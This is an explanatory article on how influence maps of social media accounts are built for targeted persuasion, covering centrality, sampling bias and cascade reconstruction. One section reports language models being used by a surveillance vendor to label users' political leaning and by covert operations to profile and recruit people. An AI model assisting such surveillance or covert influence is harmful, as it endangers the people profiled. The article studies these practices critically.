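# AI mapping of influence networks on social media for targeted persuasion

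## What an influence map is and who makes one

An influence map is a network of social media accounts and the links between them, with notes on which accounts spread content and which audience each account belongs to. People make these maps to decide whom to approach with a message and how to word it. They use the text of public posts and public data on who follows, replies to or reshares whom. From this they produce a ranked list of key spreaders and a set of audience segments. Key spreaders are accounts whose posts or reshares should reach unusually many further people. Audience segments are groups of accounts that the mapmaker treats alike because they share inferred traits, opinions or links.

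Both products are inferences, because platform data record that someone reshared a post but not whether it changed that person's mind, and often not where the person came across it.

### Six accounts and a bus route

Ana runs a neighborhood news account. Ben and Carla follow her. Dev and Ella follow Ben but not Ana, and Farid follows Carla. Each account is a node in the network, and each follow, reply or reshare is a link between two nodes.

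Ana posts that the council plans to cut a bus route. Ben reshares the post, and Dev and Ella reshare it from Ben. Carla replies that the buses ran empty anyway. The post and its reshares form a cascade, a tree that links each person to whoever they got the post from. Here it links Ben to Ana, and Dev and Ella to Ben. A week later Ana posts the date of the council meeting, Ben reshares that too, and Dev reshares it from Ben. Then Carla posts an article in favor of the cut, and Farid reshares it.

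Adding up the three cascades gives the resharing network. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, draw each link from source to resharer and weight it by the number of reshares. In this example, the weights are 2 for Ana to Ben, 2 for Ben to Dev, 1 for Ben to Ella and 1 for Carla to Farid.

A centrality is any score that ranks accounts by their position in a network. The simplest one adds up the weights on an account's outgoing links, and Ben leads on it with 3 against Ana's 2. Zaman and Chen (2025), in *Social Media Information Operations*, a tutorial from Yale's management school, survey more elaborate scores. Betweenness counts how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others, and Ben is the only one of the six who lies on any. Bonacich centrality is recursive. An account gets a fixed amount plus a fraction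 of its neighbors' scores, which for resharing can take the form

c_i = β + α Σ_j w_ij c_j

where w_ij is the number of times j reshared from i. Set β to 1 and α to 0.5. Dev, Ella and Farid, from whom nobody reshares, score 1 each. Ben scores 1 + 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 2.5, and Ana scores 1 + 0.5 × (2 × 2.5) = 3.5. Ana now outranks Ben, because the one person who reshares from her is himself a good spreader.

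| Account | Reshares in platform data | Reshares after tracing | Bonacich score after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dev, Ella, Farid | 0 each | 0 each | 1 each |

The platform data column reflects naive attribution. X, Bluesky and similar services typically list every reshare as if it came directly from the original poster, so Ben does not appear in the ranking even though he brought the news to Dev and Ella.

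Suppose a group defending the route has time to call one person before the meeting. That person is its seed, someone who gets the message first and who the group hopes will pass it on. The group would call Ben if it went by one score and Ana if it went by another. Choosing several seeds, which researchers call influence maximization, is harder because two good spreaders may reach the same people.

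The segments come from the same data. Reshares split the six into two groups, one with Ana, Ben, Dev and Ella and the other with Carla and Farid. Carla's reply also links her to Ana, so a program that counted replies as agreement without analyzing their text would put her among the route's defenders.

### From opinion leaders to network value

The belief that messages travel through a few well-placed people goes back to a study of an American presidential election in the 1940s. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his coworkers interviewed the same Ohio voters repeatedly during the campaign. His student Elihu Katz recalls in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that the few voters who changed their minds credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. This led to the hypothesis of a two-step flow of communication, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and, as Katz put it in *The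 Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), "from these to the less active sections of the population".

Katz and Lazarsfeld followed up on the idea in Decatur, Illinois, for *Personal Influence* (1955). They studied housewives' decisions about food, fashion, films and politics, and asked the women for the names and addresses of the people they had talked to. The result was an influence map made by hand, mostly one pair of people at a time.

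Katz himself lists the repairs the hypothesis needed. Two steps are probably too few. Influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors, influential people may lead resistance to a change as well as its adoption, and the roles of leader and follower are mostly interchangeable. If people swap roles, a ranked list is harder to sell, because Ben's top rank for bus routes is weak evidence of his rank for vaccines.

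Two computer scientists later put a price on the idea. Domingos and Richardson (2001), in *Mining the Network Value of Customers*, started from the way direct marketers value a customer, as the extra profit from contacting her alone:

intrinsic value = r₁ · P(buys if contacted) − r₀ · P(buys if not) − c

Here r₁ and r₀ are the revenue with and without the offer, and c is the cost of contacting her. They then computed the expected profit from the whole market with and without her in the marketing plan. The difference is her total value, and subtracting her intrinsic value leaves her network value, which is the profit from the people she influences, the people they influence, and so on. A company may therefore gain by contacting a customer who is unprofitable on her own, and may waste money contacting a profitable one because her friends will persuade her anyway.

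Their test used 2.8 million ratings from EachMovie, a film recommendation site. They linked each user to the five users with the most similar ratings and computed network values for 9,585 active users and one film, *Space Jam*. A few users had very high values. A value of 20 meant that contacting that user was like contacting 20 more people for free.

However, this was a simulation in which nobody received an offer, and the two researchers varied the assumed effect of an offer on buying by hand. The model's predictions of who would see a film correlated only 0.18 with what people did, which Domingos and Richardson thought respectable for a model whose only information about a film was its genre. The links between users also represented shared taste. That was defensible on EachMovie, because the site presumably based its recommendations on the ratings of similar users, so one user's rating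 could influence another user through them. On a social network, two people with the same taste may never have influenced each other.

### Who makes influence maps

Marketing and reputation firms buy influence maps ready-made. Graphika, an American network analysis company, sells a mapping service. Its product description, *Audience & Influence Mapping*, lists five steps: collect conversations across platforms, organize them into communities and actors, analyze how the communities affect each other, prioritize the "high-impact" ones, and deliver the result as guidance for targeting and messaging. Graphika says that follower counts and engagement figures don't reflect real influence, and that network centrality, the spread of narratives, engagement across communities and sustained momentum are better signals. Its criticism of follower counts is fair, but the description gives no error rate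 for the signals it prefers.

Public health campaigns have much the same need. One of the earliest influence maps in medicine began when the drug company Pfizer invited Katz and his colleagues to study how doctors in four Midwestern towns took up a new antibiotic. The researchers asked the doctors to name their closest colleagues, searched pharmacy records for each doctor's first prescription, and traced the drug's spread across the resulting map. Katz reports that the doctors whom colleagues named most often adopted the drug earliest and that cliques tended to adopt it together. Influence could explain both patterns, but a simpler explanation is that sociable doctors read more journals and similar doctors make similar choices.

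For military information units the fullest public example is a master's thesis by two US Army majors, which does not represent official policy. Ware and Siebenaller (2021), in *Identifying Influencers for PSYOP*, asked how psychological operations units, which try to change the behavior of foreign audiences, should pick social media influencers as partners. They gathered tweets carrying #Jan25, the hashtag of the 2011 Egyptian revolution, from January to March of that year. The network had 110,182 accounts, with 689,848 retweets and 783,327 mentions. To make it readable they applied a k-core filter, which strips out weakly connected accounts until everyone left has at least k ties, and raised k into the hundreds until about 100 accounts remained. A community-detection algorithm then sorted the survivors into four groups:

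- people tweeting in English to an audience abroad
- Egyptians tweeting in Arabic
- Arabic news organizations and those who shared their coverage
- bots that aggregated news about Egypt

The activists Alaa Abd El Fattah and Mona Seif ranked highest, each retweeted or mentioned by 83 accounts in the filtered network. Ware and Siebenaller were encouraged that their list matched the known organizers of the protests. The match is a reasonable sanity check but a weak test, since it only covers people who were already well known. Of the 114 accounts in the combined network, 21 had no retweets or mentions from any of the others, so the filter had let in busy accounts as well as influential ones. Wael Ghonim, the former Google marketing director who had organized protests through Facebook, was grouped with the English writers in the retweet network and with the Arabic media in the mention network,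 so his audience segment depended on which kind of link the analysts chose.

The two majors finally recommended a scorecard simple enough to fill in by hand. It covers followers, reach within the target audience, engagement rate, shares and mentions, posting frequency, and how well the influencer's content fits the behavior the unit wants. The numbers come from the platform, but a person has to read the posts to judge the fit.

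Disinformation researchers draw the same maps to see who is promoting a story. Graphika also does this work, and while monitoring the Iran conflict it tracked how accounts favorable to the Iranian government, and then Russian outlets, promoted similar messages about the US naval blockade (Graphika, 2026).

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, describes a commercial platform that used census and electoral data to profile Malaysian voters by constituency. The platform had links to a technology firm in Istanbul and also ran about a thousand fake accounts, which makes it an influence operation, an organized attempt to shape opinion that hides who is behind it. Other covert operators map individuals. Anthropic links one operation to an exiled Iranian opposition group and reports that it scraped more than 500 social media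 channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

### What language models changed

Counting reshares was easy long before language models, but reading the posts took more work and required people who knew the language. A language model can now take a batch of posts in almost any language and return a table with a row for each author. Anthropic found a surveillance vendor using Claude this way on users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, with labels for demographic group, location and political leaning and a confidence rating on each. Anthropic does not report how often the labels were right, and they would need to be checked even where the model stated high confidence.

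Staffing has also changed. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In another case, an operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria, using the model to draft messages in the local dialect and translate the answers. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so they show what is possible but may not be typical. Zaman and Chen expect the same tools to help defenders, who also have too few people to read all the posts.

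### The steps, and how errors travel

Whoever makes the map, the work breaks down into roughly the same steps.

1. **Collect** public posts, follows, replies and reshares.
2. **Trace** who got each post from whom.
3. **Separate influence from similarity.** People tend to have links to others who already resemble them, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. Dev may have reshared the bus post because Ben did, or because Dev takes that bus.
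4. **Rank** the accounts and choose seeds.
5. **Profile** everyone else and sort them into segments.
6. **Persuade**, often by microtargeting, which means sending different messages to different people according to their known or inferred traits.

Zaman and Chen formulate the whole undertaking as one optimization problem. A campaign chooses who acts, how they behave, what they post and whom they target, and its aim is to move opinions as far as possible toward its goal within a budget. The network, people's starting opinions and the rule by which opinions change are all inputs, and the campaign has to estimate each from data. The optimization doesn't correct errors in these estimates. If the network it receives shows Ben with no influence, even a very good algorithm at step 4 will find the best seeds for that network.

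DeVerna and colleagues measured how one such error affects later steps. They built resharing networks from Twitter and Bluesky data, once with naive attribution and many times with a method that guesses the likely source of each reshare. On Twitter, only about 10 percent of the accounts in the top 5 percent under either method were in the top 5 percent under both. The communities also changed, so the error at step 2 affected the segments at step 5. Nobody knows which list of top accounts is closer to the truth, because there is no record of the real cascades to check them against.

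## Who is missing from public social media data

The accounts in an influence map's data are not a representative sample of the public, which introduces errors before anyone traces a reshare. A person appears on the map only if they use the platform and publicly post or reshare something there, and the mapmaker's software collects it. Each condition excludes some kinds of people more than others.

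### Who uses which platform

The best figures for the United States come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organization that draws its samples from postal addresses. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports which platforms 5,022 adults said they ever use. Pew asked about daily use of four of those platforms in a separate survey the same year.

| Platform | US adults who ever use it | US adults who use it daily |
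|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% | 48% |
| Facebook | 71% | 52% |
| Instagram | 50% | not asked |
| TikTok | 37% | 24% |
| WhatsApp | 32% | not asked |
| Reddit | 26% | not asked |
| Snapchat | 25% | not asked |
| X | 21% | 10% |
| Threads | 8% | not asked |
| Bluesky | 4% | not asked |
| Truth Social | 3% | not asked |

Much of the research on influence maps used data from X when it was still Twitter, yet only one in ten American adults visits it daily. Men are more than twice as likely as women to visit daily. Eighty percent of adults under 30 use Instagram, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and older. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15 percent of people who stopped at high school.

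These differences can also reverse quickly. In 2023, 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans used X. By 2025, 19 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans did, so applying a 2023 correction for party to 2025 data would have made the partisan skew worse.

Some people use no social media platform, and their number may be growing. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) compared two waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US citizens. The share who used none of seven large platforms rose by about 12 percentage points among people 65 and older and by about 7 points among those under 30. Törnberg also found that Facebook and YouTube lost users, whereas Gottfried and Park found both roughly stable, so the overall trend is uncertain.

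### Users who never post

Most users mainly read. The Pew Research Center collected the tweets of a representative sample of American Twitter users in the summer of 2021 and found that the most active quarter wrote 97 percent of them. Pew found a similar pattern on TikTok two years later, when a quarter of adult users made 98 percent of the public videos, according to Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024).

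Posting has probably become rarer since then. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that 49 percent of adult social media users in Britain post, share or comment, down from 61 percent in 2024. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, changed its method between the two surveys and calls the trend indicative.

People who post about politics have stronger feelings about the parties than people who don't. Törnberg measured this with respondents' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how warmly they feel toward each party. The larger the gap between a person's two ratings, the more often that person posted about politics on both Facebook and X.

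Törnberg then weighted respondents by how often they posted, to approximate what a reader or data collector would see. On this measure, Democrats led on Twitter by about 45 points in 2020. In 2024 Republicans had a modest majority, although users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Anyone who judged the politics of X's users from its political posts that year would have picked the wrong party. The size of the swing is approximate because Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into rough post counts.

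### Posts that nobody can collect

Anyone who maps influence networks from public data cannot see private groups or messaging apps. The share of American adults who use WhatsApp rose from 23 percent in 2021 to 32 percent in 2025. Social Media Today, a trade publication, describes a move toward private message groups and cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 percent said they post less than they did five years ago. This is weak evidence for the size of the shift, and public data cannot provide better evidence.

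Even on open platforms, some accounts are private. In Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, 1,026 respondents shared a valid account name, and 917 of those accounts were public. About one in ten was therefore private, among people willing to give a pollster their account name.

Public posts can still go missing during collection. Large platforms offer vetted researchers an API, an interface through which a program can request data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of the content users see is available through these interfaces. They ran one test account on Instagram before the 2024 American election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and recorded every post the platforms recommended, more than 4,000 in total. They then looked for the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research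 APIs. Up to about half the posts were unavailable, and up to about 83 percent of the accompanying details were missing. These are the worst figures from two accounts that followed politics. Users might also have deleted some posts in the weeks or months before the researchers requested them, and both companies have since changed what they release.

Other audits of TikTok found gaps. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that the API omitted almost 10,000 advertisements and the videos of at least 1 percent of creators, and that its error messages did not explain why. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) sampled videos by their ID numbers instead of searching for them, which gives a nearly complete slice of what people posted in a given period. This sample differed substantially from what earlier researchers had obtained through the API.

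The search terms used to collect data also determine who is included. Ware and Siebenaller's map of the Egyptian revolution, for example, contained only tweets with one hashtag, so it left out Egyptians who discussed the protests without that hashtag.

### Why 50 million accounts can be worth 100 interviews

It is tempting to think that a very large data set makes up for all this. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out when it does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between the average in a data set and the average in the whole population:

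error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data cover, σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population (large when people disagree), and ρ is the correlation between holding the opinion and being in the data. If supporters of a policy are more likely to be in the data than opponents, ρ is positive and the data overstate support.

The derivation gives each person a value R, which is 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. The error equals the covariance of R with the opinion, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the standard deviations of R and the opinion, which are √(f(1−f)) and σ. Dividing by f gives the formula.

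To see what a data set is worth, compare its squared error with that of a simple random sample of n people, which is about σ²/n. The two are equal when

n ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

Suppose a country has 250 million adults and a mapmaker has data on 50 million of them, so f is 0.2. If ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, then n is 0.25 × 400, or 100. The 50 million accounts give an estimate only as accurate as interviews with 100 people chosen at random.

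A small difference in coverage is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. In a country evenly split on a policy, the data would only have to cover 22 percent of supporters and 18 percent of opponents. The estimate would then be 55 percent support instead of 50. The usual margin of error for 50 million responses is about a hundredth of a percentage point, so the estimate would look extremely precise despite being 5 points off. Accuracy depends more on the fraction of the population covered than on the number of accounts. In a population of a billion, the same 50 million accounts with the same correlation would give an estimate about as accurate as interviews with 21 randomly chosen people.

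Real correlations can be smaller and still make a large sample much less informative. From a large survey about the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump, meaning his voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses are only about as informative as a random sample of about 400.

Analysts cannot estimate ρ from the data alone, because everyone in them has R = 1. They need an outside benchmark, such as an election result. The formula also assumes that the recorded opinions are correct. On social media, software usually infers opinions from posts, and its mistakes are a further source of error.

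*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. One survey recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week, and another, by the Census Bureau, recruited about 75,000 people every two weeks. The third had about 1,000 respondents per wave, drawn from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by mail, giving internet access to those who need it.

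By May 2021 the Facebook survey was 17 points too high, the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high, and the small panel was off by about 4 points. In April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official counts were imperfect, but even with a 5 percent error in them, the Facebook survey was at least 14 points too high.

The two big surveys often got comparisons wrong as well as the level of vaccination, although people commonly defend biased data by saying that its comparisons are still reliable. The surveys' errors grew from a few percentage points in January to the size they reached in May, so they exaggerated the rise in vaccination. In March their rankings of the states agreed only weakly with the official one, though the agreement was much better by May.

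### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters correct unbalanced samples by reweighting them to census figures. They divide the population into groups, for example by age and sex, average the opinions in each group, and combine the averages, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

Suppose that half the adults in Ana's town are under 50, but 80 percent of the accounts in the data belong to people under 50. Among the younger accounts, 60 percent oppose the bus cut, and among the older ones, 80 percent do. Across all the accounts, opposition is 64 percent. Weighting the two age groups equally, to match the town's adult population, raises it to 70 percent.

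Reweighting improves the estimate if older people who post think like older people who don't. But the older residents who post may be the ones angriest about the bus, and perhaps only 55 percent of all older residents oppose the cut. In that case, if the figure for younger residents is right, true opposition is 57.5 percent, and reweighting has moved the estimate further from it. In Meng's terms, reweighting removes the part of ρ that the cells account for but leaves any selection within each cell. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey had this problem. Its estimate was more than 10 points too high even after weighting for both race and education. Bradley and colleagues attribute the small panel's accuracy more to careful recruitment than to later adjustment.

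Census weights can't correct for traits that the census doesn't record, such as how much someone dislikes the other party or whether they ever post. And if a demographic group is missing from the sample, it has no members to give a larger weight to. Statisticians often fill such gaps with multilevel regression and poststratification. They fit a model that predicts opinion from traits, use data from similar groups to estimate opinion in groups with few or no members in the sample, and weight each group's estimate by its census count. The estimate for an absent group is an informed guess, which fails if its members differ from the people used to fit the model.

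### Predicting elections from posts

Elections are a good test of whether posts represent the public, because the true result becomes known on a set date. The early record is poor. In 2010 a German team led by Andranik Tumasjan reported that the number of tweets mentioning each party closely matched the result of the 2009 federal election. In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Andreas Jungherr and two coworkers replied that the match depended on the dates chosen and that the team had counted only parties already in parliament. When they included the Pirate Party, which won no seats, it had the most mentions.

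The computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello reviewed research on predicting elections from tweets and concluded, "No, you cannot predict elections with Twitter". *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) found no paper that had predicted a future result. All of them explained afterwards how a prediction could have been made. They ignored the silent majority and the age of Twitter's users, and counted fake accounts and propaganda as if they were voters. When Gayo-Avello applied similar methods to tweets from the 2008 American campaign, they wrongly showed Barack Obama winning every state, including Texas. The tweets came disproportionately from young people in cities.

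Gayo-Avello also objected to judging methods against a coin toss. Incumbents usually win, so a method should do better than a forecast that they will. In one study he reviewed, a model using facts such as party and incumbency reached 81 percent precision, and adding Twitter data raised it to 88 percent.

Language models have since made a more serious attempt possible. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) describes five polls of X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign, all published before the result was known. For the last poll, a language model read the profiles and recent posts of about 1,050 people and guessed their age, sex, income, ethnicity, past vote and current preference. Cerina searched for people discussing everyday trending topics as well as politics, set quotas for each type of person, and applied multilevel regression and poststratification.

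The poll performed impressively for a sample of its size. It predicted the winner correctly in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada. Its errors were about average for pollsters, and its state margins were about a point more accurate than YouGov's.

Still, the method relied heavily on the 2020 results, which Cerina used in some of the instructions to the language model, in the quotas and in the statistical model. A simple baseline that moves each state's 2020 margin 2.5 points toward the Republicans, the national shift that Cerina's poll estimated, also gets 50 of 51 right, missing only Michigan. So the number of correct calls is weak evidence that the posts contained information about individual states. The poll couldn't rank the seven swing states by margin, and only 61 percent of the actual state margins fell inside its 90 percent intervals.

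The largest errors involved groups that the data represented badly. Other polls showed Hispanic voters moving about 19 points toward the Republicans, while Cerina's showed a shift of 1 point. Cerina suspects that the language model labeled right-leaning Hispanic users as white. If so, reweighting by ethnicity would not have corrected the error, because it relied on the same labels. It was also hard to find enough of the youngest and oldest voters on X.

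### Missing accounts and network positions

Leaving one person out of the data changes an average only a little, but it can change the positions of several other people in a network. In the bus example, Ben leads with 3 reshares to Ana's 2. If Dev's account is private, the data omit the two reshares that came from Dev, so Ben drops to 1 and Ana takes the lead, even though nothing about Ben has changed.

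If Ben's account is private, his three reshares will probably be credited to Ana, as they are under naive attribution. If an API omits Ana's account and posts, both of her cascades disappear, and Carla, who supports the cut, becomes the top spreader with a single reshare.

Network data is less complete than the share of accounts suggests, even when accounts are missing at random. With a random half of all accounts, ρ is close to zero and the average opinion will be about right. But a link is recorded only if both of its accounts are in the data, so about a quarter of the links remain. A chain of three accounts, such as Ana to Ben to Dev, has about a one in eight chance of remaining. Missing accounts therefore affect scores that depend on chains, such as betweenness and Bonacich centrality, more than simple counts of reshares. Reweighting doesn't help, because giving Ella a larger weight does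 not restore her link to Ben.

Public data leave out links that run through private channels, even when both people are on the map. If Ella and Farid share a family group chat, news can pass between the two sides of the bus dispute every evening, while the public data show no reshares between the two groups.

### Estimating opinion or reaching active users

How much these gaps matter depends on the purpose of the map, since, as Meng points out, the same data can be very good for one purpose and useless for another. A campaign that wants a few accounts to reshare its posts doesn't need data on people who never reshare anything. Its population is the active accounts. If its data cover nearly all of them, f, the fraction of the population covered, is close to 1, and the error in any average over those accounts is small.

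That defense has limits, because gaps in an API can also hide active accounts, including popular ones, and because silent users still read posts, vote and decide whether to get vaccinated. A campaign that chooses its wording based on how frequent posters react tailors it to people with unusually strong political feelings and lacks data on how everyone else reacts.

The group defending Ana's bus route could use a biased map to find Ben. But if it wants to tell the council what share of residents opposes the cut, it would do better to interview a few hundred randomly chosen residents than to analyze every public post in town.

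## Reconstructing who passed a post to whom

Even a complete collection of public posts would not show where each person saw what they reshared. DeVerna and colleagues call working this out the cascade inference problem. For every reshare, the mapmaker has to choose a parent, the account whose post or reshare led to it. Those choices determine the resharing network, so the ranking and the segments both depend on them.

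### Why the path is hidden

Facebook and Instagram show outsiders only how many times a post was reshared. X, Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads release individual reshares, but usually with naive attribution, which credits every reshare to the original poster even if the resharer saw the post through someone else. A post that went from friend to friend thirty times therefore looks the same as one that thirty followers reshared directly from its author.

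Follow links could narrow down the possible sources if people saw only posts from accounts they follow. That was still roughly true on Facebook in 2020, when the feed showed posts from friends, groups and followed accounts, plus advertisements. It is much less true now. DeVerna and colleagues report that at least half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, and that friends' content accounts for 17 percent of the time people spend on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram. The X figure comes from a 2023 company blog post. The Facebook and Instagram figures come from Meta's 2025 brief in an antitrust case, where low numbers helped its defense, and they exclude content from followed pages and celebrities.

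Even before feeds changed, people found posts in ways other than through the accounts they followed. In *Revisiting Information Diffusion Beyond Explicit Social Ties*, Tamura, Tsugawa and Watabe (2025) studied four older Twitter data sets and looked for reposts by people who followed neither the author nor anyone who had already reposted. They cite two earlier estimates. Taxidou and coworkers could explain about half of all spread by follow links and another 13 percent by interactions such as quotes. Myers and coworkers attributed 29 percent of spread to sources outside the follow network.

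Unexplained reposts were more common among people far from the author in the follow network. Tamura and colleagues argue that private accounts alone would not produce this pattern, so some people must have found the posts through search, trending lists or other websites. These reposts led to fewer further reposts than ordinary ones, but they carried posts into more distant communities. A map that omits them therefore loses little of the repost volume but more of the contact between audience segments.

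### Inferring links from timing

Some of the first reconstruction methods were for blogs, where writers often picked up a story without saying where they had found it. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) used only the time at which each site first mentioned each story. A single story is weak evidence, since any site that mentioned it earlier could be the source. But if one blog repeatedly mentions stories soon after another blog does, a link between them becomes likely.

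Their algorithm, NetInf, assumes that a site passes a story along each of its outgoing links with a small probability β, after a delay Δ. Short delays are more likely than long ones. The probability of a delay is proportional to either e^(−Δ/α) or 1/Δ^α, where α controls how fast it falls. If a story spread along a particular tree, the likelihood of the observed times is

β^q × (1−β)^r × (product of the delay probabilities)

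Here q is the number of links the story traveled along, and r is the number it could have traveled along but didn't. A huge number of trees can fit the same times, so NetInf uses an approximation to score a whole network against all the stories at once. It adds links one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the score. Each new link helps less as links are added, which let the three researchers prove that the resulting network's score is close to the best possible.

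NetInf found more than 90 percent of the links in validation tests. Some of the tests used synthetic cascades, which are easier to reconstruct than real ones because they follow rules the researchers chose. When applied to 170 million blog posts and news articles from one year, NetInf produced a network in which a small core of media sites supplied information to the rest.

The method assumes that the network stays the same throughout and that each site gets a story from only one other site. *Uncovering the Temporal Dynamics of Diffusion Networks* (2011), which builds on NetInf, also assumes that the data include every site that picked up the story, and social media data rarely come close to that. Timing can also mislead. If Dev and Ella both post about a story they read in the same newspaper and Dev posts first, the algorithm may draw a link from Dev to Ella. *A Novel Approach to Participant-Level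 Influence Calculation in Viral Cascades* (2023) points out that NetInf produces a network but no influence scores for individual accounts, so the mapmaker still has to calculate them.

### Using the follower graph

Social platforms show who follows whom, a clue to a post's path that blogs lacked. Early Twitter researchers didn't use it and instead assumed that anyone who posted "RT @name" had got the post from the named account. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) describes this assumption as mostly inaccurate.

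In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Goel, Anderson and colleagues reconstructed about a billion cascades of links to news, videos, pictures and petitions that people posted on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. For each person who posted a link, they looked for accounts the person followed that had posted it earlier. If several had, they generally chose the one that had posted it most recently as the source. If none had, they treated the person as the start of a new cascade.

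The researchers estimated that they had identified the right parent 95 percent of the time. In 75 percent of cases, the person had used Twitter's retweet button or credited someone by name, and the researchers considered those parents almost certain. In the rest, the person gave no credit, so the researchers used the most-recent rule. They tested that rule on the official retweets, where it picked the known parent 79 percent of the time. Three quarters of cases at nearly 100 percent accuracy and one quarter at 79 percent average out to about 95 percent.

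However, the known parents in this test were inferred, because Twitter's data included only the original tweet. The researchers worked out who had brought it into the person's timeline, relying on the fact that the timeline showed each tweet only once, however many friends retweeted it. This was reasonable before Twitter ranked timelines by algorithm, but the 95 percent figure doesn't apply to a feed that is half recommendations.

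To describe the shape of a cascade, Goel and colleagues introduced structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the tree:

v(T) = 1/(n(n−1)) × Σ_i Σ_j d_ij

where n is the number of accounts and d_ij is the number of links on the shortest path between accounts i and j. A large star scores about 2, and long branching chains score much higher. Even among pictures and videos with 10,000 or more reposts, the median was below 3. Most popular content had spread mainly through one big broadcast, for which naive attribution is roughly right. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, so naive attribution would hide most of the people who spread them.

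The best-known study to use the follower graph is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They collected about 126,000 English-language rumor cascades from 2006 to 2017, on stories that six fact-checking organizations had rated, and combined retweet times with follow links to infer who passed each post to whom. They reported that false stories spread farther, faster and deeper than true ones.

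Other researchers have reanalyzed these trees many times. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size and found that the differences in shape almost disappeared. False stories had deeper trees mainly because their trees were bigger. Reconstruction errors can affect any finding about depth but not the finding about size, because the number of retweets doesn't depend on who got the post from whom.

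### What Facebook's own data add

Facebook's researchers can see clicks, which outsiders can't. Suppose Dev clicks on Ben's reshare of Ana's post, then goes to the original and shares it from there. Naive attribution credits Ana. The researchers used a procedure called rechaining, which credits Ben because Dev clicked on his reshare first. They acknowledged that this fails when someone clicks on several reshares.

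González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, worked with Meta on the largest such data set, which covers the roughly 1.02 billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They used a simpler rule, linking each reshare to the post whose share button the person pressed, so they would credit Ana in this example.

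The rule avoids guessing about clicks. It describes resharing behavior and may miss how people came across a post. Users can't always choose which copy they reshare. If Ben's reshare is private, Dev may be able to share only the original. If Dev copies and pastes the text, his post becomes the root of a new tree.

The trees also have gaps. For privacy reasons, the academics had detailed data only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, which make up 1.2 percent of the total but more than half of all views. The data exclude minors and people outside the United States, so about 49 percent of the trees have missing intermediaries. The team reconnected the separated branches with as few new links as possible. The academics also couldn't see which users took part in which trees. Outside researchers therefore can't identify key spreaders from this data, even though it is the most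 direct record of resharing they have worked with.

The results on false news partly disagree with those from Twitter. Among Facebook posts with equal numbers of reshares, those that fact-checkers had rated false had deeper trees that grew more slowly. Reconstruction errors probably don't explain the disagreement about speed, because timestamps show how long a post takes to reach a given number of reshares. González-Bailón and colleagues point to Facebook's rules, which penalized pages and groups, but not ordinary users, for repeated false posts. Users, who have far smaller audiences than pages, started 89 percent of the large false trees.

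### Probabilities instead of a single parent

DeVerna and colleagues dropped the requirement that people reshare only from accounts they follow. In their method, Probabilistic Diffusion Inference, everyone who posted or reshared earlier in the cascade is a possible parent. The method gives each candidate a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Repeating the draw produces many versions of the same cascade.

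Two assumptions determine the probabilities. One is that people are more likely to have seen a post from an account with many followers. For person i and candidate j, this gives

p^F_ij = F_j / Σ_k F_k

where F_j is j's follower count and the sum runs over all candidates. The other assumption is that a recent post is a more likely source than an old one. It uses one of NetInf's two delay formulas. With Δ_ij as the time between j's post and i's reshare, and after constants cancel,

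p^T_ij = Δ_ij^(−α) / Σ_k Δ_ik^(−α)

A higher α favors recent posts more strongly. The final probability is a weighted average of the two:

p_ij = γ p^F_ij + (1−γ) p^T_ij

At γ = 1 only followers matter, and at γ = 0 only recency does. The researchers tested γ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and α values of 1.1, 2 and 3.

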